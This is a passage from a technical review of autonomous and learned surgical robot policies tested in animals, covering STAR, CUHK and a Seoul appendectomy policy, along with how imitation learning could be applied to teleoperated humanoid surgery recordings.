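Breathing is the most regular disturbance. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021), in *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*, imitated it in bench tests by moving artificial intestine 3 millimetres, 14 times a minute. Their robot was meant to place each stitch 3 millimetres from the cut edge, so a mistimed needle could miss the tissue.

Blood and smoke are less predictable, and either can hide the part of the image that the software needs. The electrically heated instrument produces smoke while it cuts, and the burn changes the colour of the tissue. A policy may therefore get images unlike its training images during cutting, when a mistake would matter most.

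The anatomy also changes during the operation. In the live pigs, swelling sometimes made the intestine too thick for the suturing tool's jaws. Gas leaked out around the instruments, and pressure from the trocars bent the tool. The pigs differed in size, which affected where the ports should go and what the robot could reach.

On artificial intestine, the robot placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. In live pigs it placed 66% correctly, even though the team ran it more cautiously. This is about the most direct measurement available of how much harder a living body is for an autonomous robot. The chest would probably be harder still. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, an August 2026 review, breathing and the nearby great vessels are likely to delay autonomy there.

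### STAR: glued markers and a planner written by engineers

The robot used on those pigs was the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, from Johns Hopkins. An earlier version had stitched intestine in live animals, but in open surgery, with the intestine held still outside the body. The version Saeidi and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* in 2022 operated through ports. It sewed together the two ends of a cut intestine, a procedure called anastomosis.

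People did a lot of preparation. A surgeon found a loop of small intestine, cut through it, and hung the two open ends from the abdominal wall with threads. The team then put dots of fluorescent dye and glue on the corners of the tissue. The dots glow under near-infrared light, so a near-infrared camera can track them instead of the intestine itself.

One robot arm held this camera, along with a second camera and a projector that measured the tissue's three-dimensional shape. The other arm held a motorised suturing tool. A neural network used the movement of the dots over the previous two seconds to classify the tissue as moving or paused between breaths. It was right 90% of the time in the live pigs, compared with 58% for a simpler method that detected changes between video frames.

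Engineers wrote the rest of the planning by hand. When the tissue paused, the software measured its surface and laid out stitches 3 millimetres apart between the markers. It checked whether the tool would collide with anything and offered the operator a plan. Once the operator approved, the robot timed each approach so that the tool reached the tissue during a pause. The rule for when to start moving was

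$$t_{\text{start}} = nT - \frac{d}{v}$$

where $T$ is the length of a breathing cycle, $d$ is the distance to the tissue, $v$ is the tool's average speed, and $n$ is the smallest whole number that puts the start in the future. At 14 breaths a minute, $T$ is about 4.3 seconds. A tool 20 millimetres away that moves at 10 millimetres per second needs 2 seconds, so it sets off 2.3 seconds into the cycle. After each stitch, the software compared the markers with their earlier positions and recommended a new plan if any had moved more than 3 millimetres.

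In four pigs, STAR placed 86 stitches. The operator had to adjust the tool's position for 29 of them, by about 4 millimetres on average. For comparison, the team also did one operation by ordinary laparoscopy and had to reposition the needle for 9 of 21 stitches. STAR therefore needed slightly fewer corrections per stitch, but a person had to notice and make them.

STAR took about 62 minutes per pig, including nearly 19 minutes of planning and supervision. The comparison operation took 26 minutes. All four pigs completed a week of follow-up, and their tissue had healed about as well as the comparison animal's.

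Saeidi and colleagues place STAR at Level 3 because the software proposed plans and a person chose between them. The label fits the bench tests better than the pig operations, in which the team limited the choice of plans, had the operator fine-tune the starting position, and required approval before the needle fired, all for the animals' safety.

*The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* describes STAR as still the most advanced preclinical example of autonomy. That is reasonable if the test is whether the animal survives, since a leaking intestine can kill it. But nearly everything in the system was specific to suturing intestine, and dissecting a gallbladder would require a new planner and probably new markers.

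Axel Krieger worked on both STAR and SRT-H, the later robot that clipped and cut gallbladder ducts ex vivo. In Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins' AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery*, Krieger says the newer work brings the field closer to coping with the "messy, unpredictable reality of actual patient care". SRT-H's learning from demonstrations is probably better suited to that than STAR's planner for one kind of stitch, but of the two robots, only STAR has operated in a living body so far.

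### Hong Kong: policies that learned in a simulator

Engineers and surgeons at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) wanted one system that could do several tasks using endoscope images, without markers or extra sensors. Long and colleagues described it in *Science Robotics* in 2025, in the same issue as SRT-H. CUHK (2025) announced that the robot had pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal.

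CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* divides the software into four parts:

1. Visual parsing picks out the relevant objects in the image and estimates how far away they are.
2. A "perceptual regressor" turns this into numbers that describe the physical situation, presumably including the position of the gauze or tissue relative to the gripper.
3. The policy uses those numbers to choose a movement.
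4. A visual servoing controller keeps checking the camera image as the instrument moves, and corrects its position.

The team trained the policy by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many movements and gradually favours those that score higher. Early attempts are close to random and would be unsafe in an animal, so the training took place in SurRoL, a surgical simulator the team had built. The team then moved the policy to a real surgical robot, the Sentire, with no further training.

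This policy takes positions rather than images as input. Simulated tissue doesn't look much like real tissue, so a policy that relied on images would usually fail in the animal, but a position means the same thing in the simulator and the animal. But the policy depends on the vision software. If that software misplaces a vessel by 5 millimetres, the policy will move to the wrong place, and only the servoing stage can correct the error.

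The software planned the movements. A person presumably chose each task, but CUHK doesn't describe what people did during the live tests. MedTech Spectrum's headline, *Cornerstone Robotics completes world's first clinical validation of autonomous surgery*, is misleading because "clinical" normally refers to patients and this was an animal test. CUHK describes the robot more modestly, as a possible "third hand" for the surgeon.

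CUHK's announcement is good evidence that each task can work in living tissue, but it gives no success rates for the live animal. The Hong Kong robot also did one task at a time, whereas SRT-H had to complete 17 in order.

### Seoul: recording a surgeon who isn't using a robot

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital and the company Rosota reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that a learned policy had cut through the appendix in three live rabbits with an electrically heated instrument. They believe this was the first time a learned policy had switched on such an instrument in a living animal. The Hong Kong tasks didn't involve heat.

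At Johns Hopkins, people recorded the demonstrations at a robot's console. Surgeons do most keyhole surgery by hand, which leaves video but no kinematic data. In a sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, about three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations were done this way.

Yee and colleagues built a small device that clips onto the shaft of an ordinary instrument, outside the body. A straight instrument in a trocar can move in only four ways: it can tilt in two directions, roll, and slide in or out. A motion sensor measures the tilt and roll. A second sensor shines light down the shaft and measures the distance $r$ to the trocar. If the shaft is $\ell$ long from the sensor to the tip, the depth inside the body is

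$$d = \ell - r.$$

A magnet on the handle shows how far the jaws are open.

In tests against a robot arm whose position the team knew precisely, the device measured depth to within about 1.4 millimetres. When the team estimated the instrument's position from the video instead, the error was typically 10.7 millimetres, which is too large for operating on a rabbit's appendix.

The measurement of left-right direction drifts in an operating room, so the team didn't give it to the policy. Instead, the team trained the policy on movements relative to where the instrument was at the start of each 1.6-second stretch, over which the drift is tiny. This also meant the trocars didn't have to be in the same place for the robot as they had been for the surgeon.

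### Matching the sensors' delays

The readings from every sensor arrive late, some much later than others. In the first version of the device, which the team used on dead rabbits, the tilt and roll readings were about 25 milliseconds late and the camera image was 42 milliseconds late. The depth reading was 349 milliseconds late, mostly because the device averaged it over time to smooth out noise.

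The depth reading lags behind the picture by 307 milliseconds, so if the surgeon slides a grasper inwards at 30 millimetres per second, the reading is about 9 millimetres too shallow. The recording then pairs an image of the grasper touching the appendix with a depth well short of the appendix. A policy trained on hundreds of these pairs learns to reach at the wrong time.

The correction is simple once the delays are known. For an image stamped with time $t$, the team took each sensor's reading from

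$$t + \tau_{\text{sensor}} - \tau_{\text{camera}}$$

where each $\tau$ is a measured delay. For depth this meant taking the reading from 307 milliseconds later, and for tilt and roll from 17 milliseconds earlier.

To measure the effect of the correction, Yee and colleagues trained the same policy on corrected and uncorrected recordings and ran each version 16 times in a simulator. The policy lifted the appendix in 13 runs (81%) with the correction and 3 runs (19%) without it, a difference too large to be due to chance.

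The result applies most directly to the first device. For the live rabbits, the team built a better one, whose depth reading lagged by about 60 milliseconds, close to the camera's 55-millisecond delay. The timing still needed correcting, but by much less. The team didn't test the live policy without that correction.

### Lower error, less safe behaviour

The team compared 31 designs before choosing one. The usual quick way to compare policies is by offline error, the average difference between the policy's movements and the surgeon's on recordings kept out of training. Calculating it is safe and takes few resources because no robot has to move.

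Here it was misleading. The team also ran each design in a simulator with organs modelled on those of a dead rabbit, and counted "trocar violations", runs in which the instrument strained more than 10 millimetres from its pivot point, usually because the policy was pushing hard on something. A "full approach" meant lifting the appendix, reaching the cutting site and closing the jaws on tissue, all without a violation.

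The main designs used DINOv3, a large vision network already trained on general images. They differed in how many of its blocks of layers the surgical training could change.

| Vision network | Offline error | Trocar violations | Full approach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3, no blocks changed | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
| DINOv3, last block changed | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| DINOv3, last two changed | 0.146 | 19% | 50% |
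| DINOv3, last three changed | 0.143 | 56% | 38% |
| DINOv3, last four changed | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |
| ResNet-18, an older and smaller network | 0.145 | 88% | 12% |

The design with four blocks changed had the lowest offline error in this table, but it strained the trocar in 11 of its 16 runs. The policy with uncorrected delays also had a lower offline error than the corrected one (0.138 against 0.148), although it could hardly lift anything.

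There are two likely reasons. Offline error counts a harmless difference in the path through empty space the same as a difference next to tissue. It is also calculated only on images from the surgeon's own recordings, so it doesn't measure what happens after the policy makes a mistake. A network with more freedom to change can match the recordings more closely and still be worse at recovering from its mistakes.

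The team chose the design with one block changed because it had the highest rate of full approaches. It couldn't choose on violations alone, since a policy that does nothing never strains the trocar. Each design had 16 runs, so the smaller gaps in the table could be luck. The team also did not fit the simulated tissue's stiffness to the real animal, but these limits cast less doubt on the overall trend.

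Checking the camera more often can make a robot perform worse. The chosen policy planned 16 small movements at a time, carried out three and then planned again. When the team made it plan again after every movement, violations rose from 19% to 69%. One possible explanation is that successive plans differ slightly, so a robot that keeps switching between them never follows any one of them for long.

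### Training on live rabbits

For the live experiments, the team retrained the same design from scratch. A surgeon operated on four rabbits with the devices attached in one operating-room session. The team kept 849 of the 1,003 recordings, a little over two hours in total.

Each animal's appendix could be cut off only once, so in most recordings the surgeon rehearsed the cut by pressing the pedal for the electric current while the current was off. Only the last recording from each animal included a real cut. The policy therefore had at most four examples of living tissue burning, and hundreds in which the pedal was down and the tissue did not change. It still learned when to switch on the current, but it had very little chance to learn how to respond to smoke or a bad burn.

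The team then tested whether training on dead rabbits first helped. It trained some versions from scratch and others starting from the policy it had trained on dead tissue. With a quarter of the live recordings, starting from the dead-tissue policy lowered offline error from 1.41 to 1.22 (on a different scale from the table's). With half the recordings, the two approaches had equal error, and with all of them the difference was about 1%. Every version passed the same checks on details such as when the jaws closed and when the current came on.

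Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must train on live tissue. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that training on dead tissue first adds little once there are about 400 live recordings. They didn't test the policy trained on dead tissue on a live rabbit, so they don't know how badly it would have done. They also relied partly on offline error, which their own simulator tests had shown to be a poor guide.

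### Who did what in the four operations

The finished system was a diffusion policy, which started with a random movement and refined it in eight passes until it fit the current image. Its inputs were the endoscope picture, the roll, tilt and depth of both instruments, and the phase of the operation. The four phases were approaching with the grasper, lifting the appendix, approaching with the cutting instrument, and cutting. The policy needed the phase as an input because it received only the last fifth of a second of images, which isn't enough to tell whether the appendix is about to be lifted or cut.

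The team had intended a second network to identify the phase from the video. In the live operations, its output matched the surgeon's judgment on only 24.6% of steps, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random. The network had been trained on images from a different endoscope setup, and it had already failed in tests on a dead rabbit, where it typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds. In the simulator, replacing the correct phase with this kind of prediction cut the rate of successful lifts from 81% to 31%.

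Before handing over control, the surgeon placed the instruments and compared their positions with those in the demonstrations. The surgeon also set the phase by pressing a key and could take back control at any moment. The policy moved two general-purpose robot arms, holding ordinary instruments, at half the speed of the demonstrations. It determined where the tips went, when the jaws closed and when to request the current. The current came on only if the cutting jaws were closed, the policy had requested it twice in a row, and the operator's safety switch allowed it.

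| | Rabbit 1 | Rabbit 2 | Rabbit 3 | Rabbit 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completed under policy control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time under policy control | 34.2 s | 16.8 s | 14.7 s | None |
| Current on | 4.6 s | 3.0 s | 3.2 s | None |
| Largest strain at the trocar | 0.20 mm | 0.21 mm | 0.84 mm | None |

In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over one arm with its joints close to their limits. A safety program stopped the arm before the policy could do anything, and the team finished by hand. The failure was in the handover, and the policy succeeded in all three attempts it made. A hospital would still count one failure in four operations, because every operation requires a handover.

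All four rabbits survived the week of follow-up with no visible abnormality. The strain at the trocar stayed far below the 5-millimetre limit while the policy was in control, and exceeded it that day only while a person was steering the arms.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a learned policy can cut living tissue, but it is limited to three runs on one day, with 66 seconds of policy control in total. "Completed the appendectomy" means that the policy grasped, lifted and cut the appendix after a surgeon had positioned the instruments. The surgeon also decided when to go from lifting to cutting, which makes this shared autonomy. Yee and colleagues use that term and say they don't claim full autonomy.

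### Other results up to December 2026

Shanghai MicroPort MedBot's Toumai robot may have done in a live pig what SRT-H did ex vivo. The company says the robot clamped and cut the bile duct of a 30-kilogram pig on 24 December 2025, according to The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention*. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig without any human assistance* (2026) reports that the robot got 88% of the steps right at the first attempt and then corrected the rest.

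If the company's account is right, the result is important because the pig was breathing and could bleed. But Firstpost doesn't report the number of steps, so 88% could mean seven out of eight. It also doesn't say who exposed the duct or who decided it was the correct one, which makes "without any human assistance" hard to accept as stated. A surgeon could have done the entire dissection before the robot started, as people did at Johns Hopkins.

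A team in Dresden trained a policy only on a plastic model, then tested it in live pigs. In Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (2026), the surgeon points at a piece of intestine with one instrument, and the robot grasps that piece and pulls it taut. The policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on intestine from dead pigs. The team shows some successful runs in live pigs but gives no success rate. It attributes failures there to the policy's depth errors during grasping, and plans to add depth measurements from the two-lens endoscope.

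There seems to be no published case, as of December 2026, of a learned policy cutting or stitching a patient's internal organs.

### How the humanoid operations compare

The table puts the San Diego operations next to the three autonomous systems with the fullest published accounts.

| | What the robot did | What chose the movements | What people did | Robot time per animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
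| San Diego humanoid, two pigs | Dissected around the gallbladder's duct and artery, then peeled the gallbladder off the liver | The console surgeon | Made every surgical decision and placed the clips | 56 and 32 minutes, including some clipping by hand |
| STAR, four pigs | Sewed two ends of intestine together | A planner written by engineers | Cut, hung and marked the intestine, approved plans, adjusted a third of the stitches | About 62 minutes |
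| CUHK, live animal | Pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze, clipped a vessel | A policy trained in a simulator | Not described; presumably chose the task | Not reported |
| Seoul, three rabbits | Grasped, lifted and cut the appendix | A policy trained on a surgeon's movements | Positioned the instruments and set the phase | 15 to 34 seconds |

Of the four systems, the humanoid had the least autonomy and took part in the most complete operation. The surgeon used it to perform two long dissections, while STAR and the Seoul policy each repeated or finished one well-defined task. The humanoid operations lasted far longer than anything a learned policy has done in a living animal, though not longer than STAR's.

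The San Diego surgeons also had to deal with the bleeding and leaked bile in the second pig. None of the accounts of the autonomous robots describes software dealing with a bleed.

Longer tasks are harder because the difficulties build up. A pig breathing 14 times a minute takes about five breaths in 20 seconds and more than 400 in half an hour. The surgeon also changes the anatomy with every cut, so after half an hour the view looks little like it did at the start. The Seoul policy started from a scene that a surgeon had just checked against the demonstrations, and it finished before much could change.

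## Turning recordings of remote control into a surgical policy

The Seoul policy that cut through rabbits' appendixes was trained on a little over two hours of a surgeon's movements. The San Diego surgeon spent almost an hour and a half at the console, and the humanoid's software needed most of the information in a demonstration to follow the surgeon's hands. The pig operations could therefore have produced training data, although the team does not report training a policy on them.

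### What the system measured and what the team kept

These are the signals that passed through the system during an operation.

| Signal | Source | Use in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereo video | Two-camera laparoscope | What the policy sees |
| Hand poses | Sensors in the two hand controllers | The surgeon's movements before any processing |
| Clutch | Foot pedal | Shows when a hand movement should not count |
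| Jaw angle | The surgeon's pinch, converted to 0–45 degrees | When to grip and let go |
| Joint angles | Sensors in the robot's arms | Where the robot's wrists were |
| Trocar positions | Head camera and printed markers, then a filter | Needed to calculate where the instrument tips were |
| Tip poses | The software that converts hand movements into tip movements | The movements for the policy to reproduce |

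When a surgeon presses the clutch pedal and moves a hand back 80 millimetres, the controller records the movement but the instrument stays still. A policy trained on raw hand movements would learn to swing the instrument across the abdomen at such moments. Training on the target tip poses is safer because the software accounts for the clutch when it calculates them.

The system never captured some of the data a policy would need. The bedside assistant aimed the camera and held most of the tissue by hand, with no sensors on either. The Methods section also doesn't mention recording when the surgeon switched on the heated instrument, an essential part of dissection.

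Liang and colleagues published video of the operations but do not report whether they saved the movement signals. Saving them would have been easy, because ROS 2, the messaging software that connected the console to the robot, includes a tool that records every message to a file with a timestamp.

The team's availability statement covers only code. Liang released the archive as a single 80.5-megabyte file, which the host site lists as software. The file is too small to hold an hour and a half of stereo video. Movement records are much smaller and might fit, but nothing in the listing suggests that the file contains any. Other laboratories can study how the robot worked, but they have no published dataset from the operations to train on.

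If the movement signals are gone, engineers could try to reconstruct them from the video. *SurgiPose* (2025) describes how to estimate an instrument's movements from endoscope images and train a robot on the estimates. In the experiments, one da Vinci instrument lifted a flat practice pad and picked up a needle while the camera stayed still. In the pig surgeries, the assistant kept moving the camera, and there was blood and probably smoke. The Seoul team's estimates of depth from video were typically off by about a centimetre, so movements reconstructed this way would be a poor substitute for the robot's records. *SurgVIL* (2026) describes a less direct use of video, in which public surgical recordings help a policy handle unfamiliar scenes.

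### From a recording to a training example

*SutureBot*, the Johns Hopkins stitching project, is a good model for the rest of the process because its demonstrators also worked at a da Vinci research console. The team recorded video frames 30 times a second, along with the measured and commanded poses of both instruments, their jaw openings, the commanded joint angles and the positions of the pivot points.

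The images and movements have to match in time. In San Diego the robot lagged the surgeon's hand by 156 milliseconds, or nearly five images at this frame rate. Some of that lag is harmless, because a policy controlling the same robot would also be subject to much of it. But the engineers would have to know how late each signal arrives and correct for the differences, as the Seoul team did.

Next, somebody has to cut the recording into tasks and label them. The stitching project used three tasks: picking up the needle, driving it through the wound and tying the knot. Liang and colleagues divide each operation into four segments for timing, but one of these lasts 32 minutes, far too long to be a useful training task. An engineer and a surgeon would have to work together to divide the video of the dissection into actions of a few seconds, such as gripping a piece of membrane, pulling it taut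 or burning through it. They would also have to decide what to do with the time the surgeon spent hesitating or waiting for the assistant.

Labels can supply some of the intention that a recording lacks. In each recording of a needle passing through the wound, the *SutureBot* team marked the entry and exit points. The policy received these points as part of its input during training, and a person chose new ones when it ran. To measure accuracy, the team marked the targets with ink that the cameras could see only under an ultraviolet lamp. One policy inserted the needle an average of 1.3 millimetres from the target with the points and 3.2 millimetres without them. The points didn't make it complete the stitch more often.

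The San Diego recordings would allow a similar approach. A surgeon could mark where each grip or cut took place, and a policy could then learn how to reach a point that somebody else chooses. The policy would not have to learn which strand of tissue was safe to cut, which it could hardly do from two animals.

### Action chunks and the imitation loss

Many policies now predict a series of tiny movements, called an action chunk, from each image instead of just one. The forerunner of the Johns Hopkins gallbladder robot, described in *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)* (Kim, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), predicted 100 steps at a time. Each step had ten numbers per arm: three for position, six for orientation and one for the jaws. With two arms, a single prediction contained 2,000 numbers.

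Chunks make the movement smoother and help with pauses. When a surgeon holds still for a second, the images before and after the pause look the same, so a policy that predicts a single step may learn to stay still forever. A chunk that starts during the pause also includes the movement that follows it. But the robot doesn't react to new images while it carries out a chunk, so the Johns Hopkins and Seoul robots performed only the first part of each one.

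The difference that training reduces is called the loss. A common version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left\lVert \hat{a}_{i,k} - a_{i,k}\right\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of moments in the recordings, $C$ is the number of steps in a chunk, $a_{i,k}$ is what the surgeon did $k$ steps after moment $i$, and $\hat{a}_{i,k}$ is what the policy predicted.

Minimising this loss can be dangerous when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose an artery lies straight ahead, and the surgeon passes 5 millimetres to its left in half the recordings and 5 millimetres to its right in the other half. If the policy always predicts the left side, its average squared error is $(0 + 10^2)/2 = 50$. If it predicts the middle, the error is only 25. Training therefore favours going straight into the artery.

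If one side is more common, using the distance instead of its square helps because it makes the more common side the best prediction. Diffusion policies like the one in Seoul address the problem more thoroughly, since they can generate either path without averaging the two. Clear images also help if they show what made the surgeon choose one side.

A policy with a low loss can still fail at the task, as the Seoul team's simulator tests showed. To test the policy, the robot has to do the task in a closed loop, where each movement changes what the camera sees next. The *SutureBot* team had each policy attempt ten complete stitches, with a two-minute limit for most tasks, and reset the equipment by hand after a failure. A humanoid policy would need the same kind of test on a practice pad and on tissue from dead animals before anyone tried it in a live pig.

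### Learning on a robot that misjudges its own position

Before an operation, people position the da Vinci research robot's arms using unmotorized joints with imprecise sensors. As a result, the robot's estimate of where its instruments are can be wrong by up to 5 centimetres, and the error changes whenever somebody moves these joints. This problem looked as if it might rule out imitation learning.

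Kim and colleagues got around this by having the policy predict changes in position. Suppose the robot's reading is always 30 millimetres too far to the right. A surgeon who moves the tip from 10 to 16 millimetres produces readings of 40 and 46. Both readings are wrong, but the difference is still 6 millimetres. In general, if the reading is the true position $p$ plus a fixed error $b$, then

$$(p_{t+k} + b) - (p_t + b) = p_{t+k} - p_t.$$

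The error cancels again when the policy runs, because the robot adds the predicted 6 millimetres to its own faulty reading.

The team tested this by recording a figure-of-eight path and replaying it after moving the arms to one side or the other. It also trained policies on one person's demonstrations: 224 of lifting the corner of a rubber pad, 250 of picking up and passing a needle, and 500 of tying a knot.

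| What the policy predicted | Path error after moving the arms | Pad lifted | Needle passed | Knot tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute position and orientation | 1.9–2.8 mm | 0 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 20 |
| Changes, measured from the instrument's own direction | 0.7–0.9 mm | 10 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 18 of 20 |
| Changes in position measured in the camera's directions, changes in rotation measured from the instrument | 0.8 mm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 18 of 20 |

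The absolute policies were subject to a larger error than the 2 or 3 millimetres measured in the replays, because the team put the instrument at the correct starting point before each replay, which removed most of the fixed error. The policies ran without this correction and failed every time, often driving the instruments into the rubber pad.

The two kinds of relative movement differ when the instrument has to turn, as when the left gripper rotates about 90 degrees to pass the needle. If "forward" means wherever the gripper points, the policy has to estimate the gripper's changing direction from the image before it can move correctly. Directions defined relative to the camera stay the same, which probably explains why they gave the better result.

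Kim and colleagues hope to use the same method on da Vinci robots' hospital records without first correcting the positions. However, their policies also relied on small cameras near the instrument tips. Without these, successful knots fell from 18 in 20 to 4 in 20. Hospital recordings lack such views, and the San Diego system had no such cameras either. *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) offers a possible solution. Its policy extracts depth from the two images of a stereo endoscope and predicts relative movements in directions defined by the endoscope. Without the extra cameras, it matches or outperforms earlier policies.

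### Would relative movements work on the humanoid?

Relative movements would remove some of the humanoid's errors. The robot's base drifts slowly enough that its position barely changes during a one-second chunk, so the drift error mostly cancels. A sideways error in the trocar's position mostly cancels too.

An error in the trocar's depth makes the recorded movement wrong, because it changes the lengths of the lever's two arms. In the earlier example, with 250 of the shaft's 400 millimetres outside the body, moving the top 10 millimetres sideways moves the tip 6. If the trocar is really 260 millimetres from the top, the tip moves only 5.4 millimetres, but the software still records 6. The error is about a tenth of the movement, and the policy could correct it using the next image.

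When the team recalibrated by measuring the trocars again, the calculated tip position could jump even though the instrument hadn't moved. Subtracting the position before the jump from the position after it would give a movement that never happened. The solution is to cut the recording at every recalibration and never let a chunk cross the cut. This would lose very little data because there were only twelve deployments over the two operations.

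The hand-held camera is a bigger obstacle. A da Vinci holds its own camera, so its software has at least a rough measurement of which way the camera points. The San Diego team describes no tracking of the laparoscope. If the assistant turned it by 30 degrees and the software didn't correct for this, a 10-millimetre movement "to the right of the picture" would end about 5 millimetres from where it should. Engineers might be able to work out the camera's direction by comparing the instruments' recorded movements with their movements in the video. For a policy operating on a live animal, it would be simpler to put a sensor on the camera or have a robot hold it.

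A policy can learn from a humanoid whose movements are inaccurate, as long as the errors are consistent. If the surgeon always has to command 12 millimetres to get 10, the recordings will contain the 12-millimetre commands, and a policy that imitates them will also get 10. In the bench tests, the humanoid's centimetre of error on circles varied by only about 1.3 millimetres between runs, which suggests that it made much the same error each time. Those runs don't show whether the error stays the same after the robot is moved and recalibrated, which the team had to do repeatedly during the pig surgeries.

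Relative movements would probably work for short actions on the humanoid, but nobody seems to have checked. It would be easy to test this by recording a path, recalibrating, replaying the path and measuring the difference, as Kim and colleagues did with their figure of eight.

Another approach is to train the controller to work despite the robot's errors. *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for the da Vinci research kit. The researchers first trained a "teacher" program in a simulator, where it received the exact joint positions. A "student" program then learned to copy the teacher using joint readings with random errors of up to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) and the positions of five points on the instrument in the camera image. The researchers also varied the simulated camera's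 position by up to 2 centimetres and its direction by up to 10 degrees.

The student learned to use the image to compensate for the bad readings. In the simulator, it followed paths to within about 1.2 millimetres, compared with 0.6 for the teacher. The team then used it on the real robot. For the humanoid, engineers could vary the trocar's position and the instrument's dimensions in the same way. But the method would need a more robust way of finding the instrument, because an operator has to mark the five points by hand in the first image, and blood or smoke could easily make the software lose track of them.

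### How small errors add up

A policy can match the surgeon almost perfectly on every recorded image and still fail at a long task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard limit on how bad this can get:

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions in the task, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the policy chooses wrongly in a situation from the expert's recordings. $J$ is the total expected cost of the policy $\hat{\pi}$ or the expert $\pi^*$, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

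The square comes from two things growing at once. A longer task has more opportunities for a first mistake, and more time left to go wrong after it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch the argument. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. If the policy is then completely lost, because nothing it sees resembles its training, it wastes that step and all the remaining ones, $T-t+1$ in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

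$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}\ \le\ T^2\varepsilon.$$

Suppose a policy makes one decision a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. The table shows its expected time off course, calculated from the sum on the left. The last column assumes the policy can get back on course five seconds after any mistake.

| Length of task | Chance of at least one mistake | Time lost without recovery | Time lost with recovery |
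| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 6% | 1.8 s | 0.3 s |
| 5 minutes | 26% | 41 s | 1.5 s |
| 15 min 42 s (the dissection in the first pig) | 61% | 332 s | 4.7 s |

If a policy can't recover from its mistakes, making the task five times as long produces about 23 times as much error. A policy that is right 99.9% of the time would be off course for about a third of the first pig's dissection.

Real policies usually recover from a mistake better than this calculation assumes, and some mistakes make no difference. The calculation also shows why action chunks help. A policy that plans one second of movement at a time makes 942 decisions in that dissection, while one that plans each of the 30 steps per second separately would make about 28,000. But a chunk is harder to predict correctly than a single step, so $\varepsilon$ usually rises as $T$ falls.

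### Recordings of recovery

Recovery changes the limit to

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong movement would cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The cost now grows in proportion to the length of the task. There is a condition, however: the policy's error rate $\varepsilon$ has to be low in the situations the policy itself gets into, and an expert's ordinary recordings may contain few of those.

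DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues introduced, collects examples of these situations. The Johns Hopkins team later used it on its gallbladder robot. The *SutureBot* team used a simpler version. They ran an early policy, noted how it usually failed, and recorded people finishing the task from the positions where it failed. These recoveries made up 454 of the team's 1,890 demonstrations.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can avoid the squared growth, even if it can ask the expert what to do during training. This is compatible with the earlier result because $u$ depends on the task. If a grasper misses a strand of fat, pulling it back takes a few seconds, so $u$ is small. But even the expert can't undo a cut to the common bile duct, so in that case $u$ may be as large as the rest of the operation.

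The San Diego recordings would contain unusually many recoveries, because the surgeon must have been correcting the humanoid's errors constantly. They could be more useful in this respect than recordings of a precise robot, whose operators rarely have to correct anything.

But the recordings would also contain the errors that made those corrections necessary, and imitation learning copies a bad movement as readily as the correction that follows it. *SutureBot* avoided this by starting each recovery recording after the mistake. Somebody would have to find where each recovery starts in the pig recordings, and it isn't always clear from the video whether a surgeon overshot or changed their mind.

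A better source would be a policy running on the humanoid while a surgeon watches from the console. When the policy made a mistake, the surgeon could take over with the hand controllers, and the software would record the correction. The clutch should make the takeover fairly smooth, because the surgeon wouldn't first have to match the controllers to the instruments.

### What 88 minutes could teach

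The two operations together took 88 minutes of active console time, or 81 to 84 minutes excluding the clipping done by hand. Based on the separate segments, the surgeon spent about 55 minutes peeling the gallbladders off the livers, 22 minutes dissecting the hepatocystic triangle and 7 minutes preparing to dissect.

At 30 images a second, the recordings of the two pig operations contain about 150,000 images. Divided into four-second pieces, roughly the average length of the Johns Hopkins gallbladder demonstrations, they would make about 1,250 examples, not many fewer than the stitching dataset has. The examples are less varied than that count suggests, because they all come from one surgeon and two animals, and neighbouring pieces show nearly the same scene. The Johns Hopkins team used 34 gallbladders just to teach clipping and cutting. At about 42 minutes per pig, the San Diego team would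 need some 30 operations to collect as many hours of recordings.

In a Harvard experiment described in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 160 demonstrations, totaling 54 minutes, of a cheap robot arm grasping a loose thread beside a row of stitches in silicone. They trained four kinds of policy on these recordings and gave each one 20 attempts. The policies' success rates ranged from 50% to 75%.

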